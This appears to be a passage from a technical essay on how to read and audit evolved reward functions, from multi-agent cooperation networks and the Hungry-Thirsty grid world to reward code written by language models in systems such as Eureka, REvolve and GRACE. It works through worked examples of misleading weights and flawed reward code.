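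$$v\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f} + b) = \frac{v}{c}\,\sigma(c\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c\,b)$$

because multiplying the inside of $\sigma$ by $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves the same for a unit anywhere in a deep network of this type.

Suppose a hidden unit has five input weights of 0.5, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 0.4, and the features are 4, 2, 3, 1 and 4. The weighted sum is 7, the bias brings it to 6, and the unit contributes 2.4 to the reward. If the input weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and the output weight is divided by 10, the sum is 70, the bias brings it to 60, and the output weight of 0.04 gives 2.4 again. Both versions contribute the same amount to the reward for every input, but the second would look on a plot of output weights as if evolution had disabled the unit.

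A unit can also really be off. Tongxi Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, analyses networks in which training drives some output weights to zero while the input weights stay large. A unit's effect depends on the product of its output weight and the size of its input weights, and for these units that product also goes to zero. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that the input weights can then take any values without affecting the function. So if Wang and colleagues are right about Cleanup, half of that network's input weights would be arbitrary regardless of who the agents played with.

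Even a small product can matter here. One apple stays in a player's feature for many steps, and the agent collects the extra reward at each of them. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, these rewards add up to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.975 \times 0.99} \approx 29$$

times the product. A product of 0.035 therefore makes another player's apple worth about as much as the 1 point an agent gets for its own. An output weight of 0.05 with an input weight of 0.7 is enough.

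Evolution may make extreme rescaling unlikely, though. If mutation adds 0.1 to the output weight in the example, the contribution rises from 2.4 to 3.0 in the first version but to 8.4 in the second. Mutations would disrupt the second version more often, so it may be rarer among survivors. This makes the reading of Cleanup more plausible, but printing the input weights would be a better check.

The signs of the weights are safer to interpret than their sizes, because multiplying by a positive number can't change them. The opposite signs in Harvest and the positive input weights are therefore real features of the function. Wang and colleagues say the output weights correspond approximately to a combination of the two terms in the hand-written reward from Hughes and colleagues, who penalised an agent for having more than others ("guilt") or less ("envy"). But no single unit can compute either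 term if its input weights are all positive. To detect that the agent has less than another player, a unit needs a positive weight on the other player's record and a negative weight on the agent's own. A unit with only positive weights responds to a weighted total of what the players have eaten, and can't switch on at the point where one overtakes another. At most, the evolved networks approximate guilt or envy by subtracting one such total from the other.

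### Reading the function instead

We can avoid these problems by feeding the network some inputs and looking at the reward it returns. The three networks below are invented because the published account doesn't include the evolved input weights. Like the Harvest networks it describes, all three have positive input weights and output weights of opposite sign.

| Network | Unit | Weight on own record | Weight on each other player's record | Bias | Output weight |
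|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | −40 | −0.05 |

Judging by the output weights, A and B are the same and C is the odd one out, with a second unit that looks nearly dead. The rewards group them differently:

| Situation (own record; others' records) | A | B | C |
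|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has eaten lately (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only this agent is eating fast (6; 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Only the others are eating fast (0; 6, 6, 6, 6) | −1.8 | 7.8 | −1.8 |
| Everyone is eating moderately (3; 3, 3, 3, 3) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Everyone is eating fast (6; 6, 6, 6, 6) | −1.8 | 7.8 | −1.8 |
| The same, just after a fine (6; 6, 6, 6, −44) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

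C is A with its second unit rescaled by 20, and the two compute the same reward. B gives more reward the more the others eat, while A gives less once the group is eating quickly, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues think Harvest required.

The last row shows an effect of fining that would be hard to spot in the parameters. When everyone is eating fast under A, fining another player raises the agent's extra reward from −1.8 to 0 and keeps it at or above zero for more than 60 steps, which far outweighs the 1 point the agent loses by fining. Under B, the same fine removes a reward of 7.8. So A should encourage fining and B should discourage it. Wang and colleagues observed less fining in Harvest with shared networks than with individual ones, which suggests that the evolved function wasn't much like A, even though A fits their account of the weights.

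A table like this can miss what happens between its rows, but an inspector can write out the whole function for a network this small. Each of the two hidden units is either on or off, so there are at most four cases, and in each case the reward is a weighted sum of five records plus a constant. When both units are on, A's reward is 3 minus 0.2 times the sum of the others' records, and the agent's own record cancels out. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because every game lasts 1,000 steps.

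This case is encouraging for inspection because the inputs have names and there are few enough parameters to work out the reward for any situation by hand. The evolved weights also differed between the games in a way that suggested a specific hypothesis about each. However, the error bars cover agents within a population, not repeated runs, so drift could account for some of the difference.

### An intervention that would test the reading

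Wang and colleagues didn't test their interpretation by changing the evolved networks. For Cleanup, they could delete the hidden unit with the small output weight and train new agents with the remaining network. If that unit had no effect, the group should score as well as before. New agents are needed because trained agents receive their last extra reward as an input, so editing the network would also change what they observe. In Harvest, deleting either unit should lower the score. Training agents in Harvest with the network evolved for Cleanup would test more directly whether Harvest needs a more complex reward.

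Hughes and colleagues had already run a similar test on their hand-written reward by training agents with only guilt or only envy. Guilt alone produced cooperation in Cleanup, but envy alone didn't. In Harvest, guilt helped a little, and envy helped much more because envious agents fined players who overharvested. This supports the idea that the two games favour different social rewards.

It is more doubtful that Harvest needs a complex reward. *Social Influence* describes agents trained on their own points plus 0.85 times the sum of everyone else's, a rule with no hidden units. These agents raised the group's total in both games, though some earned far more than others. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried simple reward sharing in newer versions of the games. In an open version of Harvest, the total rose from 67 with selfish rewards to 420 when every agent received the group's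 reward. In Cleanup, however, full sharing produced a total of 970, compared with 1,780 for partial sharing. The maps and learning algorithms differ from those used in 2019, so these results don't refute the reading of the Harvest network. But they make it quite possible that a plain sum would have worked there too, and that evolution found a two-part reward the game didn't require.

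## Rewards evolved for hunger and thirst: a reward that fits one learner

An evolved reward can contain terms that the learner needs even though the task doesn't require them. The clearest examples come from a grid world small enough for researchers to test thousands of reward functions on the same learning algorithm and see which led to the highest fitness.

### The Hungry-Thirsty world

The grid is six squares by six, with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations stay fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps but vary between lifetimes. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

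Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, so it has to keep going back to the water.

Singh and colleagues built this world to illustrate their idea of an optimal reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the definition as a formula:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

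Here $A$ is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, and $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$. The history $h$ is everything that happens when $A$ spends its life in $E$ learning from the reward $r_A$, and $F$ is fitness. (The definition is still in use: *REvolve* (2024), which evolves reward code with language models, takes its problem statement from the 2009 paper.)

The subscript $A$ matters most for interpretation. In the two-level scheme for PBT, the inner level was supposed to find the best policy for any reward. With a learner that good, rewarding anything except fitness would bring little benefit. Here the inner level is whatever a particular learner achieves in one lifetime, including its poor early behavior, so a reward can be selected because it makes up for the learner's weaknesses.

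### Reading the best of 3,240 rewards

The learner was Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on hunger and thirst, which makes four numbers, and tried 3,240 combinations. They scored each one with the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best, out of a coarse grid of options. This was the winner:

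| State | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows differ by a thirst penalty of 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best thirst-blind reward had a positive thirst penalty, and fitness peaked sharply at 0.04. With larger penalties, agents stayed better hydrated but drank so much that they ate too little.

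A Q-learner rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink without a thirst penalty, because thirsty agents can't eat. Singh and colleagues point out in their 2010 article that with enough time, in a stable environment, a simple fitness reward would lead to the best policy. The penalty helps because 75,000 steps isn't enough time for this learner. It therefore reflects both the rule that thirsty agents can't eat and the learner's slowness to discover such rules.

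The negative rewards for hunger also mostly reflect how the agent learns. Its value table starts very close to zero, so a small negative reward on every hungry step pushes the values of actions it has tried below those of untried ones, and it explores. If the reward were zero instead, the values would stay close to zero until the agent found food, and nothing would steer it towards untried actions.

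For a Q-learner, adding a constant $c$ to every reward has the same effect on behaviour as subtracting $c/(1-\gamma)$ from every starting value in the table. With $\gamma = 0.99$, subtracting 0.01 from every reward is the same as starting the whole table 1 higher. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 for being hungry therefore has the same best policy as a reward of 0.99 and −0.01, but the second makes untried actions look good. Singh and colleagues found that rewards of the first kind did very poorly, and they presume the reason is the lack of exploration. The −0.01 is a side effect of how somebody initialised the table, so an inspector who read it as a dislike of hunger would be mistaken.

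The remaining number, 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, is the largest. The agent can only reach this state by eating and becoming thirsty on the same step. Its chance of becoming thirsty is 10% whatever it does, so it can't act on the table's apparent preference for being thirsty after a meal. A meal is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.55$ on average, and any two numbers with the same weighted average would give the same best policy.

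### A term that replaces a memory

The 2010 article contains an even clearer case. A bird lives on a three-by-three grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

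This learner plans ahead using a model that it builds from experience, but the model assumes that the bird's current observation contains everything relevant. Under a reward for eating alone, that assumption is ruinous:

1. The bird finds a worm at the end of a corridor and eats it.
2. Its model now predicts food at that spot.
3. The new worm is always somewhere else, but the bird has no record of where it has just been, so it keeps planning for food at the old spot.

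It eats an average of 1.1 worms in its lifetime. A bird that moves at random eats 60.5.

Singh and colleagues then searched over rewards with two terms, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty term is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating the action after two steps gives 0.5, and after fifty steps gives 0.98. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. With these weights, the bird ate 408.7 worms, or about one every 24 steps.

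The reward gives novelty almost seven times the weight of food, but novelty has no value for fitness, so the weights don't show what matters in this world. The large novelty weight keeps the bird moving on from places where its model wrongly predicts a worm. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could probably do well on the eating reward alone. An inspector could test this by adding the memory, repeating the search, and checking whether the novelty weight shrinks.

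We also can't dismiss the novelty term as potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the reward counts only eating, the best policy under the bird's faulty model gets stuck, so a useful reward has to change which policy is best.

The best reward also depends on the environment. In another world, a hungry agent has to open boxes and eat the food inside before it escapes. When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open. When food appeared only in the second half of life, the best reward for the same state was −0.01. Opening a box was still the better option, because other hungry states had a reward of −0.05. Rescaling rewards preserves their signs, as the cooperation networks showed, but shifting the baseline can change them.

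### Rewards written by genetic programming

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used the same Hungry-Thirsty world but evolved the reward as a small computer program instead of a table of four numbers. The method, genetic programming, mutates and recombines programs and keeps those that score well. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, it found a reward that beat the best of the 3,240 tables, because it could use values between the ones that Singh and colleagues had tried.

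The evolved reward was slightly better again when it had the agent's position as an extra input. Position can't reveal where the food is, because the corner changes between lifetimes. The evolved program could have used position to exploit the fact that food and water are in corners in every environment, but whether it did isn't known. Niekum's two-page paper reports fitness curves but prints none of the programs, so it offers no evidence that they were readable.

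Niekum's experiment with distractors gives some indirect evidence about which inputs the programs relied on. Adding two or four random integers unrelated to the task slowed evolution only a little, which Niekum took to mean that the search quickly learned to ignore them. But how often a program mentions a distractor doesn't show how much its output depends on it. Scrambling each input in turn and measuring how much the reward changes would be more informative than reading the code.

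In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that evolving the reward may be especially useful in varied environments, in changing environments and for agents with short lives. W. Langdon notes in a bibliography of the field that the gain over the ordinary reward looked slight in the static case and larger when the environment changed or the agents died young. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra terms make up for a lack of learning time, since a learner with plenty of time in a stable world would need them less.

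### How rankings change with the learner

If a reward is fitted to its learner, changing the learner should change which rewards work best. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this on a version of the Hungry-Thirsty world with episodes of 200 steps. They built reward tables from nine possible values between −1 and 1 and left out some that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 tables. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each table for 2,000 episodes and ranked the tables by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. They then repeated the experiment with one setting changed.

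They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
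| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

(PPO, A2C and DDQN are learning algorithms that use neural networks. They take longer to train, so Booth and colleagues tested them on a smaller set of rewards that experts had written.)

A tau of 0.07 is very low. Ignoring ties, it means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8. One reward table had 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. In a larger test with 1,000 runs per setting, agents trained with it averaged about 94,000 not-hungry steps at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

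Some of the disagreement must be noise. Averages over ten runs are imprecise, which by itself pushes tau towards zero, so it would be useful to compare two batches of runs with identical settings. In the most extreme example, one reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs, but about 139,000 and 15,000 over the next thirty. That ninefold difference is still hard to attribute to luck. When Booth and colleagues retested the best rewards for each Q-learning setting, a setting's own best reward beat the top rewards from other settings in 16 of 18 comparisons.

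For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was fitness itself, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. This type of reward did very badly with the Q-learner in 2009. The two experiments differ in more than the algorithm, but the contrast suggests that much of the carefully balanced table with its penalty of 0.04 was fitted to one learner.

### What thirty experts did

People also fit rewards to learners. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Each person tried about four rewards. Of the 22 who tried several and ended up with one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

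Of the 30 experts, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to check a reward by reading it. Most of them had scored each state by how good they thought it was. One expert chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on every step.

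Another expert's reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the walk to the food was long enough that the same four numbers made staying at the water the better choice.

An inspector who checks whether each evolved weight seems reasonable is doing what these experts did. Only 30% of them mentioned that rewards add up over time. It would be safer to add up the reward for whole patterns of behaviour, as with flag runs in Capture the Flag, and to include lazy patterns such as never leaving the water.

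### What carries over to population-based training

These rewards came from people or from a search, and each stayed fixed while an agent trained. Nobody seems to have measured how much PBT's evolved weights depend on the learner, but the dependence seems likely to be strong because selection tests a weight only together with the rest of the agent. Booth and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards and other settings jointly, as PBT does, may work better than fixing the reward first. But the resulting weights may make little sense without the settings and the inherited network they evolved with.

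If a new agent with a different algorithm learns badly from an evolved reward, the weights may still have suited the original learner, so the result doesn't show that they came from drift. A better test is to remove a suspected weakness from the learner, evolve the weights again, and see which ones change, as in the proposed test with the bird's memory.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

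Repeated runs are the other main source of evidence, and most PBT studies have few. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, ran each condition five times. In their simulation, which has no fitness function, 100 to 200 agents roam a two-dimensional world, gaining energy from food and losing it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce, and those that are old or short of energy are more likely to die.

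Each agent's reward is $w_{\text{food}}$ times the food it has just eaten, plus $0.01\,w_{\text{act}}$ times the strength of its movement. A newborn inherits these two weights with small mutations, but starts learning from a random network. A reward weight therefore can't spread by being inherited alongside a well-trained network, though it can still spread by being inherited alongside a useful value of the other weight.

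After 300 to 400 generations, these were the results:

| Weight | Condition | Outcome in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Standard | Positive in all five, mostly above 4 |
| Movement | Standard | Strongly positive in two, slightly negative in three |
| Movement | Food supply moves around | Mostly negative in all five |
| Low-energy food | Ordinary food also present | Anything from negative to positive |
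| Poisonous food | Ordinary food also present | Positive in most |

Kanagawa and Doya also simulated random mutation without selection, which is the sort of baseline that the Capture the Flag study lacks. Their mutations follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, which produces mostly tiny changes and an occasional huge one. The sum of $n$ such changes is again a Cauchy variable, with $n$ times the scale. After 350 generations the scale is 7, so the chance that an unselected weight ends up above 4 is about

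$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{4}{7} \approx 0.33$$

if one ignores the cap that kept weights between −10 and 10. One run with a high food weight would therefore mean very little. Five out of five would happen by chance about once in 240 attempts, which is good evidence that selection favoured a reward for food.

The poison weight shows why it is risky to interpret a single run. An agent loses energy when it eats poison, yet in most runs the agents evolved a reward for eating it. Anyone who saw only one of those runs might have invented an explanation. But if selection had no effect on the weight, it would still be positive in at least three runs out of five half the time. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the main reward, for ordinary food, is stable, while the less important ones can evolve in many directions.

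The movement weight is harder to judge. It was positive in two runs and negative in three, a split that drift would tend to produce. However, an unselected weight would typically end up several units from zero, and all three negative weights stayed close to zero, which is weak evidence of selection. Perhaps agents with a strong aversion to moving starved. Kanagawa and Doya guess that the positive weights help newborns explore before they have found any food. If so, this is another reward that makes up for a learner's inexperience.

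Weights that hardly change can also mislead. In a smaller world, where agents ate 4.5 times as much per step, the food weight stayed only slightly positive. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, because food was so easy to get. The agents also lived much longer, which in a capped population means fewer births and so fewer mutations. Under those conditions, a small weight isn't evidence that a small weight is best.

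### When runs disagree for a reason, and agree for a surprising one

A follow-up with predators shows that disagreement between runs isn't always noise. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, gave each agent two more reward weights, one for seeing prey nearby and one for seeing predators. Prey again evolved a positive food weight. Their movement weight, which had differed between runs in the earlier study, was now positive in all five runs. The weight for seeing a predator was negative in some runs, as expected for fear, but positive in two others, where the prey had also evolved a strong reward for seeing each other.

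Both types existed within a single run. The prey population split into two lineages about halfway through, and Kanagawa and Doya compared their behavior. One lineage stayed in larger groups. The other had more loners, which turned away from predators more sharply, and it eventually outnumbered the first. These look like two working strategies, each with its own reward. The population's average predator weight would have described neither lineage, so an inspector needs the spread of weights and the family tree as well as the mean.

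The selection of runs also affects how the evolved rewards are interpreted. Kanagawa and Doya left out runs in which a species died out, and in the condition with the most food they kept only 5 of 13. In one excluded run, the predators evolved high weights for eating and for seeing prey just before they ate too many prey and became extinct. Most of the surviving runs with equally capable predators evolved a negative food weight, which may have kept hunting sustainable. Someone who saw only the surviving runs would have missed the excluded run, which is the best clue to the negative weight's function.

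Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it hit one, as much as ten pieces of food provide. In all five surviving runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. This is some evidence of selection, though five random signs would all match one time in 16. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, so agents that approached them ate more, and some survived three or four collisions. The positive reward probably reflects where food was in that particular world. Clearing the food from around the pitfalls and letting the population evolve again would test this.

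## Reward code written and selected by language models

In the cases so far, random mutations changed the reward function by adjusting a number or swapping a piece of a program. A large language model can write the reward function as a short Python program, with named terms and comments, and rewrite it based on how an agent trained on it performed. This seems like a natural remedy if evolved rewards are hard to read because nobody wrote them to be read.

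Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Eureka*, a system for training simulated robots. Its loop runs like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions (16 in the original).
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each one.
3. A fitness measure, usually the task's success rate, scores the policies.
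4. The system keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest and drops the others.
5. The model gets the winning code back, with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and writes a new batch of revisions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems, and shows one round from a real run. The model wrote eight reward functions from the same prompt for training a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the checks for working code, but the success rates of the policies trained with them ranged from 0% to 89%.

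### What differs from population-based training

Eureka's rewards are easier to audit than those in Capture the Flag because Eureka trains every policy from scratch with a fixed reward. The final policy has therefore learned from a single reward function, which an auditor can read, and the auditor has no earlier reward tables to reconstruct. A useless reward also can't spread by being paired with a good network, because Eureka doesn't copy networks.

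Some of Eureka's successors save computing time by reusing earlier policies instead of training each new one from scratch. RDA starts each new policy from the best one found so far, and ROSKA blends that best policy with a random network. As in Capture the Flag, an inspector of either system would also need the earlier reward code.

The other difference is that a language model can give reasons for a mutation. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model write a "design thought" before each program. They also found it necessary to add a step that revises the thought to match the code, because the two can differ when the model repairs an error or writes something other than what it described. A stated reason is therefore a hypothesis that somebody still has to check against the code.

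The drift calculations for Capture the Flag don't apply here either. Random mutation doesn't favor weights that look sensible, but a language model presumably does. It may put a smooth-steering term in every driving reward because driving rewards usually have one, whether or not the term ever helped a policy. A search that trains only 40 or 80 policies is unlikely to eliminate a term that doesn't help, so a term's survival is weak evidence that it matters. Deleting the term and training again would test whether it does.

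### A driving reward, term by term

*REvolve* uses GPT-4 to write rewards for a simulated car, among other tasks. It objects that Eureka is really a greedy search, because it only ever revises the current winner. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, in 13 groups, and asks GPT-4 either to change one term of a parent or to combine terms from two parents. It prints an abridged example of a combined reward, which amounts to this:

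$$r = \text{clip}\Big(e^{-a\Delta} \;+\; e^{-b\,\max(0,\;20-d)} \;-\; 100\,c,\;\; -1,\;\; 1\Big)$$

- The first term is for speed. $\Delta$ is the gap between the car's speed and its target, so the term is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.
- The second is for keeping a distance. $d$ is the distance in metres to whatever is in front, and the sensor can't see beyond 20 metres. The term is 1 on a clear road and smaller when something is close.
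- The third subtracts 100 if the car has collided with something ($c = 1$).
- The last operation, clip, cuts any total above 1 down to 1 and raises any total below −1 to −1.

Each line looks reasonable. But the following table shows what the whole function returns, with invented values of 0.5 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$:

| Situation | Speed term | Distance term | Total before clipping | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
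| Target speed, clear road | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Target speed, obstacle 5 m ahead | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Parked, clear road ($\Delta = 9$) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 3 m/s too slow, obstacle 5 m ahead | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Collision at target speed | 1.00 | 0.14 | −98.86 | −1 |

A car parked on an empty road earns as much as one that drives perfectly, and a car at the target speed loses nothing by tailgating. This doesn't depend on the invented values. Both exponentials are always positive, so the total passes 1 as soon as either of them reaches its maximum. (The lines omitted from the printed example could change this, but only if they subtract something.)

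Clipping also reduces the collision penalty, from −100 to −1 on the step when the crash occurs. But a crash ends the episode, so the agent loses all later reward. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, a long future of 1 point per step is worth nearly $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The main deterrent is therefore the loss of future reward, which results from the simulator's rule for ending episodes and appears nowhere in the reward function.

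Anyone with a pocket calculator can find these faults before training a policy, which would be impossible with a large neural network. But someone who checks only whether each named term is sensible will miss them all, because the faults come from the line that adds the terms up.

### People as the fitness function

REvolve also changes how reward code is selected, using human judgements in its main version. In each generation, ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds per clip, and choose the better driving in each pair, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations. An Elo rating converts these choices into a fitness score for each reward function. The evaluators also tick boxes for what was good or bad about the driving, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the code.

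Eureka selects rewards with a written fitness measure, so an inspector can compare the evolved reward with that measure. REvolve also defines fitness measures, but it uses them to compare methods and to run a second version without human judges. Its main version selects rewards by human evaluators' votes. REvolve also gave GPT-4 a written task description, which specifies smooth driving without crashes, near the centre of the road and at 9 to 10.5 metres per second. An inspector can check the reward code against the measures and the description, but the evaluators may have favoured something that neither mentions. They also judged only short clips, so a car that drives well but crashes once an hour would probably still get good votes.

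A new group of evaluators preferred the final driving policy to one trained on an expert-written reward, giving them Elo ratings of 1,575 and 1,397. A human driver was rated 1,586. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the evolved reward's driving to the expert-written reward's about 74% of the time. The expert-written reward also came last in the other two tasks, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. Each search ran with only two random seeds.

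Even good reward code reveals little about the policy trained on it. In a further test, the REvolve researchers used their best driving reward to train new policies in a different environment with more moving traffic. These policies lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. Rereading the reward function would not have revealed this problem, because the function had not changed.

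### The case for readable code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for this approach, calling rewards written as code "inherently interpretable and verifiable". Its system receives expert demonstrations but no description of the task. A language model evolves code that should give high reward in situations from the demonstrations and low reward elsewhere. Fitness measures how well the code separates the two.

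One of their printed rewards, for setting a timer on an Android phone, shows how readable code can make a flaw easy to find. The program works out the requested time by searching the user's instruction for digits followed by "hour", "minute" or "second", and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds no digits. A reader can therefore predict that an agent told to "set a timer for half an hour" would earn full reward for setting a one-minute timer. Finding this flaw took a few minutes of reading, which also suggested how to fix it.

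Sapora and colleagues describe other faults that are just as easy to see in the code. When the agent had to open two doors in order, the evolved code often ignored the order. When the agent had to move two balls to particular rooms, the code sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. According to the paper, adding an example of the mistake to the data easily fixes such errors.

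The word "verifiable" needs qualifying. On the simulated maze tasks, the evolved code separated expert situations from the rest with an accuracy of 1.0. Yet on one of them, opening the door that matches a key's colour, policies trained on the evolved reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the task's true reward. Passing the test on the demonstrations did not ensure that an agent could learn the task from the code, because learning depended on how the reward guided the agent through all the situations that no expert would get into.

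### A comment that contradicts its code

Readable names aren't guaranteed either. Another reward printed by Sapora and colleagues is for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and its inputs are numbered instead of named. The first lines carry a comment announcing a strong bonus for negative values of features 0 and 1, because the expert's values are usually negative. Adding up all the lines that mention each feature gives this:

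| Feature | Contribution if $x$ is negative | Contribution if $x$ is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | $-2.5\,\lvert x\rvert$ | $-2x$ |
| 5 | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | $+3x$ |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 | 0 | $-x$ |
| 8 and 9 | 0 | 0 |

The code penalizes negative values of features 0 and 1, although its comment describes a bonus for them. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the code pushes both features towards zero and penalizes negative values slightly more. The language model seems to have treated "the smaller of 0 and $x$" as a bonus, but this term is negative when $x$ is negative.

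Only feature 5 can contribute positive reward. It is forward speed in the usual ordering of Hopper's observations. Knowing this makes the function immediately understandable, but a reader has to look it up in the simulator's documentation.

The method still worked. Policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards scored 2,143 on average, against 2,212 for policies trained on the simulator's own reward. Selection depends only on how the code affects a score, so a false comment can survive as easily as a true one. An inspector would do better to read the code without its comments first, then check the comments against it.

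### What revision changes

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards trained better policies than expert-designed rewards on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. They also found that most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones. However, when Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, tested Eureka on steering a robot through a crowd, the robot reached the goal 86.7% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a system with a hand-designed reward.

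BIRD is the broadest comparison so far. It reimplements 14 published methods in a common framework and runs six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RDA, RF-Agent, R* and CARD) on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. All but CARD trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which here selected on benchmark scores instead of human votes, did best in three of the four task groups, and RDA beat it in the fourth. The other methods were hard to tell apart. Only four of the 30 design choices tested separately clearly helped, and asking the model for a design thought did not clearly help.

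Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is probably because most of these programs are weighted sums and revision mainly tunes the coefficients, though it doesn't count the edits to confirm this. If this explanation is right, an inspector faces part of the same problem as with the table of thirteen weights, because the search changes the coefficients while the names of the terms stay the same.

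*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for rewards that have the same four terms, for holding, grasping, rotating and positioning an object, but weight them differently. Raising the grasp weight alone from 0.15 to 0.5 increased fitness from 0.19 to 0.42. Also raising the position weight from 0.2 to 0.5 increased fitness to 0.46, but raising the position weight further to 0.8 reduced fitness to 0.38. Each figure may include a good deal of luck. Still, two programs that a reader would paraphrase in the same words can differ by a factor of two in how well they train an agent.

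BIRD also measured how far the evolved rewards were from the benchmark's hand-written reference rewards, using the EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three of the four methods measured, about 0.3 for the other, and 0.65 for random rewards. So the language model's first attempts were already much closer to the reference than random rewards were.

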